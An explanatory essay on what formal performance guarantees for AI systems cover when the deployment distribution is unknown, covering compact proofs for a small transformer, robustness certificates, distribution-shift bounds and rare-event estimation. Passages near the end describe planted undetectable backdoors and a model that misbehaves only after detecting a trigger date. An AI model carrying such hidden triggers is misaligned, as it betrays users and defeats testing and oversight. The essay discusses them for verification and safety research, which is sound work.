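# What a proven performance guarantee means when the deployment distribution cannot be specified

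## What a proof of performance contains

A proven performance guarantee is a mathematical proof that a computer system behaves as required, either on every input or on average over the inputs that stated assumptions cover. Formal verification is the discipline that produces such proofs. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers have applied it to device drivers and operating systems. More recently, researchers have tried to extend it to artificial intelligence, especially neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights that training adjusts automatically.

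A theorem covers inputs that somebody has described exactly, but nobody can do this for the inputs that a chatbot or a self-driving car receives. Nobody knows the system's deployment distribution either, meaning how often each input occurs in real use. The proof is still valid as mathematics, but how it applies to the system in use depends on how the theorem's assumptions relate to the real setting.

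### The parts of a guarantee

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, list three things an engineer must supply before verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. A program called a verifier then outputs yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. Some tools also provide a proof with a "yes". *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the core of this as M ⊨ P, "the model M satisfies the property P", and adds a term for the environment to make the assumptions about it explicit.

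A guarantee has four parts: a system model M, a property P whose formal statement is the specification, an environment assumption, and a proof that M satisfies P when the assumption holds. The environment assumption is what the proof takes as true about everything outside the system, including which inputs can arrive.

Only the proof is purely mathematical. The model describes a program running on a physical computer, the environment assumption describes the surroundings, and the property describes what somebody wants. In older applications these descriptions were fairly easy to get right. A device driver, for example, exchanges a limited set of signals with the operating system, so an engineer can prove the property for every permitted order of those signals. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) says that the correctness of traditional software is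 relative to a fixed and known model of the machine, while AI systems, especially robots, act in surroundings their designers only partly know.

### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

Most guarantees about AI systems take one of two forms. The average-case form is

E[f(x)] ≥ b, for x drawn from D.

Here x is an input and D is a probability distribution, which gives how often each input occurs. The function f scores the system's behaviour on x, E[·] is the average of that score over D, and b is the lower bound that the proof establishes. If f(x) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is the accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this template for a small neural network that picks the largest of four numbers, with every input equally likely. The template works for any score you can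 define formally, but it also allows useless bounds. For example, every system has an accuracy of at least 0, so proving that bound rules out nothing of interest, and the guarantee is called vacuous.

The worst-case form is

P(x) holds for every x in X.

X is the input domain, the set of inputs the theorem covers, regardless of how often each occurs. Robustness theorems for image classifiers are a common example. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) defines a network's answer on an image x as robust when every image within distance ε of x receives the same answer. X is then a small ball around x.

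The difference between an average-case and a worst-case proof matters when the frequencies of the inputs change. If a system has 1,000 possible inputs and is proven right on 99% of them when all are equally likely, it may fail on ten. If it does, and users send those ten half of the time, its accuracy in use is 50%, even though the theorem is still true. A worst-case proof over the same 1,000 inputs would hold however their frequencies changed, but it would not cover any input outside that set.

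A two-line example shows why the domain cannot be left out even when the distribution can:

mid(low, high) = (low + high) / 2, rounded down.

For all whole numbers 0 ≤ low ≤ high: low ≤ mid(low, high) ≤ high.

The proof is that low + high lies between 2 × low and 2 × high, so half of it lies between low and high. It uses no probabilities. But the theorem is about whole numbers of unlimited size, and the largest standard integer in the programming language Java is 2,147,483,647. If low and high are both 1.5 billion, their sum overflows to a negative number, and the computed midpoint is about minus 647 million.

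Programmers made this mistake. The line comes from binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by checking the middle and discarding half. Bloch (2006) recounts in *Extra, Extra* that Jon Bentley published a version with a correctness proof in a 1986 textbook, and that the flaw went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch's own version in the standard Java library had the same flaw for about nine years, until it broke someone's program. One can repair the theorem by shrinking its domain so that low + high stays below the limit, or by changing the formula to low + (high − low) / 2, which never forms the large sum.

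For neural networks, the domain is often much smaller than the name of the property suggests. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, points out that work on robustness in computer vision often covers only changes of bounded numerical size, while changes in practice come from rain, fog or people altering the scene. Fog can change a photograph of a street by far more than the bound allows.

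### From a specification to a requirement

A proof that a program meets its specification still leaves open whether anybody gets what they wanted. The standard account of that further step comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, express it as an entailment:

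W, S ⊢ R.

R is the requirement, a condition people want to be true in the world. S is the specification, which constrains only what the machine does at its boundary with the world. W is knowledge of the world, the facts that are true whatever the machine does (Jackson and Zave call it E). The formula means that R must follow logically from W and S together.

Their example is a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo, with a coin slot, a rotating barrier and an electric lock controlled by a small computer. R is that entries never outnumber payments. The computer cannot enforce this directly. It receives a signal when a coin drops and another when a visitor pushes the barrier to its halfway position, but none when the visitor enters. It can only lock and unlock the barrier, so it cannot make anyone pay.

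So Jackson and Zave use facts about the turnstile. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push. Nobody can push the barrier while it is locked. Hydraulic damping puts at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push. The computer can therefore keep entries from outnumbering coins by keeping pushes from outnumbering coins. Whenever the numbers of pushes and coins are equal and the barrier is unlocked, the computer must lock it within 760 milliseconds. That rule involves only signals the computer receives or sends, so it belongs in S.

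A verifier could prove that the turnstile software obeys the 760-millisecond rule. The zoo's income depends on the damper as well.

### Three gaps

The entailment helps to separate three places where a system with a proof can still go wrong.

**Deployed artefact and modelled system.** The proof is about the modelled system M, which differs from the deployed artefact. Most proofs about neural networks treat the weights and sums as exact real numbers, while computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in single precision, a common format, and 1 in double precision. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour changes with the precision or the order of operations. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

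Murray measured how much rounding matters for one family of certificates. The certifier computes a constant L that bounds how fast the lead of the network's top answer can shrink as the input moves. If the lead at x exceeds L × ε, no input within distance ε of x can change the answer. Murray took a network that classifies handwritten digits, added a million to every value in its last hidden layer, and subtracted the effect at the output. The two changes nearly cancel in exact arithmetic, but they leave large rounding errors in floating point. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and a formally verified certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the running network classified differently. The same search found no such image at the usual distances on the three unaltered networks in the study. Rounding therefore seems to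 be a minor concern for an honestly trained network of this kind, but a serious one when the weights come from someone with a reason to cheat.

**Implementation and specification.** A controller that locks the turnstile after 900 milliseconds violates the specification S. Proof is the right tool against this kind of failure, which it rules out entirely for the modelled system. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* cites seL4, an operating system kernel that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification.

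The specification-world gap is the difference between what the formal statement covers and what people need in the real setting. It can open because W is false. For example, the damper wears out, a second visitor follows too quickly, and correct software lets someone in free. The gap can also open because R was written too narrowly. Jackson and Zave define an entry as an event in which a visitor pushes the barrier home. A visitor who climbs over the barrier does not count as entering under this definition, so W, S and R all remain true even though the zoo loses the fare.

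The usual example of a false W is the accident involving a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. Ladkin recounts in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* that the plane landed in a thunderstorm, overran the runway and went over an earth bank. Two people died. Van Lamsweerde suggests in *From Worlds to Machines* that the cause may have been a wrong assumption in the braking logic, that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. On a wet runway, the tyres can ride on a film of water without turning.

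*Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* describes a more complicated sequence. The aircraft touched down lightly on its right landing gear, and the left followed nine seconds later. The automatic systems released the spoilers and reverse thrust only then, because they required both legs to be compressed. The wheel brakes, which depended on wheel rotation, began to work about four seconds after that. So the assumption that a landed plane presses on both legs seems to have caused more delay than the assumption about wheel rotation. The investigators also faulted the crew, who came in about 20 knots too fast with a tailwind above the permitted limit. They calculated that the landing needed more runway than was available. The false assumptions delayed the braking, but the report does not support blaming the crash on them alone.

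### Why a deployment may resist description

Dealing with the specification-world gap takes more than care because W often cannot be written down completely, for at least four reasons.

The inputs may be open-ended. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in rush-hour city traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, let alone their possible values. The older remedy of allowing any behaviour works badly here. If the model lets a pedestrian cross four lanes in a tenth of a second, the verifier will report collisions that could not happen on a real street, and the real faults will be hard to find among them.

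The setting may change after the proof is finished. Binary search is a clear example because the program stayed the same. The program fails on lists of about a billion items or more, a size that Bloch calls "inconceivable" for the 1980s and common at Google by 2006. Nobody had needed to write down the assumption that lists would be shorter, and it became false as computers grew.

Sometimes the system's outputs alter its later inputs. *Gathering Requirements*, a set of lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of predictive policing. Software directs patrols to a district, the patrols record more offences there, and those records feed the next prediction. The distribution D in an average-case theorem then cannot be fixed beforehand, because it depends partly on which system the police install.

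Finally, somebody may be trying to make the assumptions false. The CMU slides include a news report about a weight that police reportedly found in a Tesla. Drivers attach such weights to the steering wheel so that the car registers hands on it. As with the aircraft wheels, the assumption is that a certain signal occurs if and only if a certain fact holds. Rain made the assumption about the aircraft false by chance at Warsaw, but a driver with a weight can make the one about the car false on purpose on every trip.

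Under an average-case bound of 99.9%, an attacker needs to find only one input on which the system fails and can then send it repeatedly. A worst-case theorem rules out failures on every input in X, so the attacker has to use an input outside X or violate another of the proof's assumptions.

### The order of work

Someone judging a proof can start by identifying M, P, and D or X in the theorem. They can then calculate how much the bound weakens if the inputs differ from those assumed, and consider whether a guarantee that needs no known distribution would serve better. Finally, they can check the proof's other assumptions, such as exact arithmetic.

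The next step is to write down the assumptions about the environment, divide them among the system's components using contracts, and monitor whether they hold while the system runs. Each contract pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a promise about its behaviour. If the property concerns the effects of the system's actions, the proof also needs a mathematical model of those effects. With these tools, we can ask which properties that matter for AI alignment, from limits on permissions to honesty, we can specify well enough for a proof to be useful, and how to state the remaining doubt about the assumptions.

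## Reading the theorem: a small transformer proved accurate

The theorem in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* is a good first example because the problem is small and simple to specify. Given four whole numbers from 0 to 63, the network must output the largest. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks on this task, each from a different random start. Training used 384,000 random sequences per network, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. They then wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to every network. The networks are right on 99.92% of inputs on average, so a perfect proof would establish an average accuracy bound of 0.9992.

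### The theorem and its two parts

For this task, the average-case template becomes

E[f(t)] ≥ b, for t drawn uniformly from the 64^4 sequences,

with f scoring a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0, as before.

The proof uses a program C and a mathematical argument Q. C takes a network's weights and returns a number, and Q proves that, for every network of this design, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. Running C on one network's weights gives that network's bound b. The whole proof is Q together with a complete record of the run. Since the record is far longer than Q, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

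One argument Q can therefore cover all 151 networks, but each network has its own theorem and its own b. The bounds below are averages over all 151 networks.

If C always returns 0, Q is immediate but the bound is vacuous. C can instead run the network on all 16.8 million sequences and count the right answers. Q is again immediate, because the count gives the accuracy itself. This brute-force proof takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) operations. The researchers chose sequences of four numbers because brute force was not feasible for longer ones. For sequences of twenty, it would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took.

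### How knowledge of the network shortens the proof

A shorter proof requires some knowledge of how the network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a network's weights carry out. The networks here are transformers, the design behind current language models, reduced to one layer with a single attention step. That step gives each of the four numbers a weight and mixes information about them in those proportions. This mixture, together with a separate direct path from the last number in the sequence, determines a score for each possible answer from 0 to 63, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

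Gross and colleagues found that a number's weight grows exponentially with its size. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4, so 50 gets more than 200,000 times the weight of 40. The mixing step then copies the number with the most weight to the output. The order of the numbers and the direct path hardly matter.

The "cubic" proof uses part of this knowledge. Its argument Q shows that a network of this design is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences. These contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For (10, 50, 20, 30), they include (10, 50, 10, 30) and (20, 50, 20, 30). The number of cases is on the order of 64^3 instead of 64^4, and C needs about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer than brute force. The average bound is 0.9531.

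The missing 4.6 percentage points arise because the proof must assume the worst about whatever it leaves unexplained. Interpretability researchers usually test an explanation by ablation, removing the parts of the network that the explanation ignores and measuring whether performance drops. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on the attention weights, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, so position seems unimportant. But measuring this requires running the network over the inputs, which the short proof is meant to avoid. Without that measurement, the proof has to give the unexplained part the most damaging values, which the researchers call pessimal ablation. In the cubic proof, C takes the worst order for each combination of numbers and certifies the combination only if the network is sure to be right even then.

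The "sub-cubic" proofs avoid going through all the triples. They bound several parts of the network separately and add up the worst cases, even if no single input could produce them together. Suppose one part adds k to a score and another subtracts k, where k lies between 0 and 10 depending on the input. The total is always 0, but adding the separate worst cases gives 0 − 10 = −10. Gross and colleagues remove much of this error by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the worst cases. These proofs also count a sequence as wrong if its second-largest number is too close to its largest.

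| Proof | Operations | Average bound | Sequences not certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 13,000 (all real errors) |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.9531 | 787,000 |
| Sub-cubic, with averaging | 2^21 | 0.702 | 5.0 million |
| Sub-cubic, without averaging | 2^21 | 0.349 | 10.9 million |
| Sub-cubic, crude bound on the direct path | 2^21 | 0.0000034 | all but about 57 |

All five bounds are valid, but the last is vacuous for any practical purpose.

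Proofs that use more knowledge of the network tend to be shorter, and therefore to have looser bounds. Among proofs of the same length, though, the bound is tighter for networks that fit the explanation better. In one group of sub-cubic proofs, the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound between networks. This suggests that understanding a network helps to tighten the bound, but the evidence comes from a single toy task.

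### Why unexplained errors compound

The attention weights come from multiplying four matrices, or tables of numbers. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, leaving what looked like noise. In the network they examined most closely, the product of the four remainders changes the difference between two attention scores by less than 1.85. The noise is harmless because raising an input number by 1 changes its score by about 7 on the same scale.

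Finding this out requires multiplying the matrices, which takes more computation than the shortest proofs allow. They have to bound the product using the sizes of the four remainders. One measure of size that is quick to compute is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10 for the four remainders. These multiply to 1,932, which gives a bound of 2,732 on the change in score differences. That is more than a thousand times the true value, and about six times the difference in score between the numbers 0 and 63. Such a proof therefore cannot rule out that the noise makes the network prefer small numbers to large ones.

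Multiplying the sizes gives the right answer only if the errors in each matrix line up with those in the next in the worst way. In the trained network the errors mostly cancel, but a proof needs a reason for this that takes less computation to check than the multiplication itself. A better method lowered the bound to 5.67 but still multiplied some of the matrices. Without those multiplications, its bound was 97.

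Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small. That would be a serious problem for deeper networks, where each layer adds more products to bound. They suggest estimating typical errors instead of worst-case ones. These estimates might be useful, but they would not provide a proven guarantee.

### What the theorem covers

The proof uses the uniform distribution in its last step. C certifies sequences in groups, adds up the sizes of the certified groups and divides by 64^4, which treats every sequence as equally likely. The earlier steps do not depend on how often each sequence occurs.

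Someone who knows the real frequencies can therefore weight the groups differently, as described in an appendix to the paper. According to that appendix, the bound may be poor if the new distribution is far from uniform, because the proof then uses too little computation on the common inputs. As noted in another appendix, the same grouping allows a bound for any distribution over valid sequences, but that bound can be as low as 0 if all the inputs in use come from uncertified groups.

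A uniform distribution can also hide a weakness. The copying step is unreliable for numbers below about 7. Only 2,401 sequences, about one in 7,000, consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6, so the average would barely change even if the network failed on all of them. In an application where the numbers rarely exceed 6, most inputs would be such sequences.

The cubic proof leaves 787,000 sequences uncertified. The network gets most of them right, since brute force finds only about 13,000 errors, but the cubic proof alone does not rule out failure on all 787,000.

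Gross and colleagues note that one can compute the average exactly even over infinitely many inputs, provided that the probability density is a function a computer can calculate and the set of inputs is compact, a technical condition that makes exhaustive checking possible. But somebody still has to write the distribution down as a program, so this does not help when nobody knows the deployment distribution.

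The theorem does not cover sequences of five numbers. The network stores one vector for each of its four positions and has none for a fifth, so its output on such a sequence is undefined. The researchers trained new networks for five, ten and twenty numbers and reused their proof strategies. The cubic proof gave average bounds of 0.941, 0.914 and 0.884, and ran in under two minutes. The argument Q also applies to longer sequences, but each new network needs its own run of C and has a separate theorem.

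### Certificates for small regions

Most research on verifying neural networks aims at local robustness certificates, which are worst-case guarantees for a small ball of inputs around one chosen image. Verifiers can produce these certificates for much larger networks than the ones above.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual competition between verification tools. On each problem, a tool has a limited time to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

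*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 16 sets of problems in the main track. A year later, the competition ranked 13 tools on 24 sets. α,β-CROWN won both times.

α,β-CROWN calculates upper and lower limits for the values inside the network over the whole region, layer by layer. If the limits on the output are tight enough, the property holds. Otherwise the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. The limits become loose for much the same reason as in the compact proofs, but here the tool can spend more time to tighten them.

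The people who propose the problems choose how hard to make them, so the 94% is not a success rate for networks in use. One set uses vision transformers with two or three layers and about 70,000 weights. Its designers left out images that a quick attack could break or a simple method could certify, and allowed each colour value to change by at most 1/255, one step on the usual scale. Another set uses a network with 138 million weights, but some of its problems change only a single pixel, so a network's size is a poor guide to how much a certificate covers.

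A better measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within ε alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks trained for certified robustness. One of them, which sorts small CIFAR-10 photographs into ten categories, classifies 83.54% of the test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04% at ε = 2/255. A similar network built for ε = 8/255 has an ordinary accuracy of 57.19% and a certified accuracy of 35.49%.

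Some of the shortfall comes from the verifier, α,β-CROWN. A wider version of the first network is more accurate, at 85.37%, but its certified accuracy is only 60.28%. For 14% of the test images, the verifier had not finished after 1,000 seconds, so these images count as uncertified whether or not the network is robust on them.

Even with perfect certified accuracy, the certified regions would cover very little of the input space. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each. Ten thousand regions of radius 2/255 together contain less than one in 10^5,000 of the possible images. This fraction exaggerates the problem because most possible images are meaningless noise, but a new photograph of a cat in the test set would still almost certainly fall outside every certified region. Running the verifier on the new photograph could show that the network's answer is stable under small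 changes, but not that it is correct.

For text, even choosing the region is difficult. One set of problems in the competition includes a small network that recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers generated rewordings of each question, turned them into vectors of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around those vectors. A proof covers every point in the box, but many of those points may match no sentence, and a rewording that nobody generated may lie outside the box.

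Worst-case proofs can cover a whole domain when a network has few inputs. In one set of problems, the task is to prove that controllers for simple physical systems satisfy a safety property throughout a bounded space of two to six dimensions. The networks have only a few thousand weights. Its creators note that most existing problems cover only small regions around data points or part of the possible states.

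### Whether compact proofs can grow

Gross and colleagues planned to extend their method to a transformer with an additional kind of layer, trained on modular addition. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging explanations of neural networks, lists work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as further examples of compact proofs. The paper treats the method mainly as a way to grade explanations. A researcher turns an explanation into a verifier program, then judges the explanation by how tight the program's bound is and how little computation the program needs. A bound of 0.70 on a network that is 99.92% accurate may be useful for grading an explanation, even though it would reassure few users.

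Some advocates of formal methods in AI security consider the original paper close to a negative result for verifying neural networks directly. The task was a toy and the transformer was about as simple as transformers get, yet the proofs still needed only slightly less than cubic computation. These advocates expect proofs about anything like a current language model to require too much computation to be practical, and would rather verify the ordinary software around it.

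Gross and colleagues leave open whether the proofs scale. They think this depends largely on whether interpretability scales, and they see a poor bound as a sign that researchers don't yet understand the network. They also concede that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

The pessimists seem right for now, but the cubic growth in computation may not be the main obstacle. Extending the cubic formula to a vocabulary of 100,000 words and inputs of 1,000 words gives roughly 10^22 operations, a few percent of what it took to train GPT-3. A large company could afford that. However, the formula applies only to networks with one attention layer, where the inputs interact through a single weighted average, so checking three numbers at a time is enough. Deeper networks lack this shortcut, and their errors can compound across more layers. A proof about a language model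 would also need a formal score for its answers and a distribution over its prompts, whereas the task of finding the largest of four numbers comes with an exact right answer and a complete list of inputs.

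## How much of a guarantee survives when the inputs change

The cubic proof by Gross and colleagues gives an average accuracy bound of 0.9531 under the uniform distribution. Here, D is the theorem's distribution and Q is the distribution in use (in the previous section, Q stood for the mathematical argument). If we know how far Q is from D, we can convert a bound under D into a bound under Q with a line of algebra.

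### Two transfer rules

Let F be the set of inputs on which the system fails. A theorem with bound b means that D(F), the probability of F under D, is at most 1 − b. The error rate in use is Q(F).

The distance rule relies on the total variation distance d, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that D and Q give to any one set of inputs. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common. F is one of the sets in question, so

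Q(F) ≤ D(F) + d ≤ (1 − b) + d,

and the accuracy under Q is at least b − d.

The ratio rule relies on a number r such that no input is more than r times as likely under Q as under D. Adding up the probabilities of the inputs in F gives

Q(F) ≤ r × D(F) ≤ r(1 − b).

With b = 0.9531, the proof allows an error of up to 0.0469. A distance of d = 0.1 lowers the guaranteed accuracy to 0.853. A ratio of r = 10 raises the possible error to 0.469 and lowers the guaranteed accuracy to 0.531. The guaranteed accuracy reaches zero when r is about 21.3.

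Which rule is better depends on how the inputs change. If users send only a tenth of the sequences, all equally often, then r is 10 but d is 0.9, so the distance rule guarantees only 0.053. If instead one sequence makes up an extra 1% of requests and the rest follow D, then d is about 0.01 and the distance rule guarantees 0.943, while r is about 168,000 and the ratio rule guarantees nothing.

The ratio rule also widens the gap between a tight proof and a loose one. Brute force establishes 0.9992 for the same networks, which still guarantees 0.992 at r = 10, but the gap between the two proofs grows from 4.6 percentage points to 46. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, sort the published bounds in a similar way, by whether the difference between the distributions adds to the original error, as it does in most of them, or multiplies it.

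Both rules assume that the right answer to an input stays the same. This is true when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but it may not be true of spam filtering, because one person may welcome an advertisement that another considers spam. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) quotes a theorem by Shai Ben-David and others that includes a further term for how much the right answers differ between the two settings.

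### Why d and r are hard to find

Calculating d means comparing D and Q on every set of inputs, and calculating r means comparing them on each individual input. Nobody can do either without knowing Q. People usually have a log of past inputs, so they would have to estimate d and r from that.

A log can show that r is large but hardly ever that it is small. Even if 100,000 logged sequences are all different, some unseen sequence could still make up one in 200,000 requests. Each sequence has a probability of one in 16.8 million under the uniform distribution, so r would be 84, far above the 21.3 at which the guarantee runs out.

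Estimating d fails for a different reason when there are many possible inputs. Suppose a coin toss for each possible input decides whether Q includes it, and Q is uniform over the included inputs. Then d is about 0.5, but a sample from Q looks like a sample from the uniform distribution over all inputs until some input appears twice. A repeat takes a few thousand draws with four-number sequences, and around 10^235 with prompts of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. Real prompts have far more structure, but an estimate of d has to use that structure, and so has to rely on assumptions about Q that may be false.

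One can use a weaker distance that compares the distributions only on the sets where two classifiers from some chosen class disagree, rather than on all sets. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) notes that a finite number of unlabelled inputs from D and Q is enough to estimate such a distance if the class is not too rich (its VC dimension is finite). If the class can pick out every set, the distance becomes total variation again, with the same difficulty of estimation.

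Using the weaker distance adds a third term to the bound. The error in use is at most the sum of the original error, the distance, and the smallest combined error on D and Q that any single classifier in the class achieves. Measuring that last term requires correct answers for inputs from Q.

### What unlabelled inputs cannot settle

A company may have millions of logged inputs but labels for few of them. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies whether a learner can use labeled examples from D and unlabeled inputs from Q to produce a classifier that works under Q.

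They considered three assumptions. The first is covariate shift, which means that each input has the same right answer in both settings and only the frequencies change. The second is that the weaker distance between D and Q is small, and the third is that some classifier in the class does well on both. They proved that covariate shift together with only one of the others is not enough. For any learner and any number of examples, some task satisfies both assumptions but leaves the learner with at least an even chance of getting half or more of the inputs wrong.

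For example, a sensor gives whole-number readings from 1 to 1,000, and the classifiers are alarms that go off above some cut-off. The labelled examples are all odd, and the readings in use are all even. Any interval between two cut-offs contains nearly equal shares of the odd and even readings, so the distance between the labelled examples and the readings in use is only 0.002. Every labelled example has the answer "no alarm", which is consistent both with no reading ever calling for an alarm and with every even reading calling for one. The learner gets the same data in both cases and must respond in the same way, so its error rates on the readings in use add up to 100% across the two cases.

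In the second world, no single cut-off does well on both odd and even readings, so the assumption that a good shared classifier exists fails. Only a correct label for an even reading would reveal this. The problem is more obvious when the distance is large. For example, labelled daytime photographs don't determine the correct labels for photographs taken at night. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise notes that training methods that force the two kinds of input to look alike inside a network cannot create labels where the original data held no information.

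A common remedy for changed inputs is reweighting, which gives more influence to the training examples that resemble the deployment inputs. Ben-David and colleagues found pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training inputs where reweighting greatly improves performance on one task and severely worsens it on the other.

If all three assumptions hold, the error in use stays small, but it is hard to know whether they hold. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) observes that most assumptions in this field are untestable in practice, and that few researchers try to test them even in controlled settings. The number of examples needed is also an obstacle. Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, this number can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, although most of the examples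 may be unlabelled.

These theorems are about learning a classifier, but their argument also applies to a fixed system with a performance proof. Any formula that computes a guarantee for Q from b and a set of unlabelled inputs returns the same number in both of the sensor's worlds, so that number must be low enough to hold in the worse one. A specification that a computer can check avoids this problem. If the task is to find the largest of four numbers, a computer can work out the right answer for each logged input and measure the network's accuracy directly. No program reliably checks whether a chatbot's answer is honest. Other methods avoid the problem by abstaining on unfamiliar inputs or by adapting as right answers arrive.

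### Failures too rare to find by sampling

An accuracy bound of 0.999999 under D allows failures on a set of inputs with total probability one in a million. Q can consist entirely of inputs from that set. In that case d is 0.999999, r is a million, and both rules correctly give a guaranteed accuracy of 0, since every input from Q may be a failure.

Random testing doesn't guarantee much more. It takes about three million consecutive tests without a failure to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate under D is below one in a million. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such failures may never show up in tests and then become routine once the inputs change.

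Someone can also plant such a failure deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) assumes that secure digital signatures exist. These are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce, and much of internet security already depends on them. Under this assumption, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any model, and no one without the key can feasibly find an input on which the original and backdoored versions differ just by querying them. For certain training methods based on random features, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, the backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data.

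A model can therefore pass a billion tests and still fail whenever the key holder wants it to. An average-case theorem can also hold for such a model, because the inputs that trigger the failure can have negligible probability under D. The result shows that such backdoors are possible, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

### Estimating very low probabilities

If sampling can't find rare failures, one might try to calculate their probability from the network's internals. This is a central goal of the Alignment Research Center, a group working on mathematical approaches to AI alignment. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) define the problem as estimating how often a model's outputs have a formally specified property, under a formally specified input distribution, when the property is too rare to find by sampling.

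They tested small transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model choosing a particular token, a word or piece of a word, as its next output. They used eight input distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled English words, each of which drew its tokens independently. They ran each model on 2^32 (4.3 billion) random inputs to find the true frequencies, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had a budget of 2^16 (65,536) runs, so plain sampling would nearly always report zero.

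Importance sampling did best. It draws inputs from a distribution that favours the rare output, then weights each hit by the ratio of the input's original probability to its new one. This requires the exact original probability of every input drawn. It also requires finding at least one input that produces the output, and that search would fail for a backdoor with a cryptographic trigger.

Their alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, needs only random samples from D. It records the network's final internal state on each sample, splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token, and it is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

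*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) re-examines this benchmark. Parulekar and Liu point out that the original comparison adjusted the raw estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody has in deployment. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens, and Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to estimate too high. Their own method keeps a population of internal states, repeatedly discards those furthest from producing the token, and varies the rest within a probability distribution fitted to ordinary states. Its estimates are less biased but more scattered. If underestimating a danger is much worse than a false alarm, Quadratic Logit Decomposition is the better choice because it tends to overestimate.

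The Alignment Research Center's 2025 report *Competing with sampling* explains why understanding a network's structure could make the probability of a rare catastrophe much easier to estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to see it once, but three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them. The report conjectures that, for uniformly random inputs, an estimator given a suitable explanation of a network can always do at least as well as sampling. With real inputs, whether the conditions are independent depends on the world as well as the network, because one angry user may bring about all three at once.

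In May 2026 the center proved a theorem for a restricted case: simple layered networks with random, untrained weights and inputs that follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from a formula for the input distribution and approximate how each layer transforms it, without running the network on any inputs. Using as much computation as running 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. The proof covers the average error over random networks, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular network.

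| Method | Networks tested | What it needs to know about the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Wu and Hilton) | Small trained transformers | Exact probability of each input; the tests used independent tokens |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition (Wu and Hilton) | Small trained transformers | Random samples from D |
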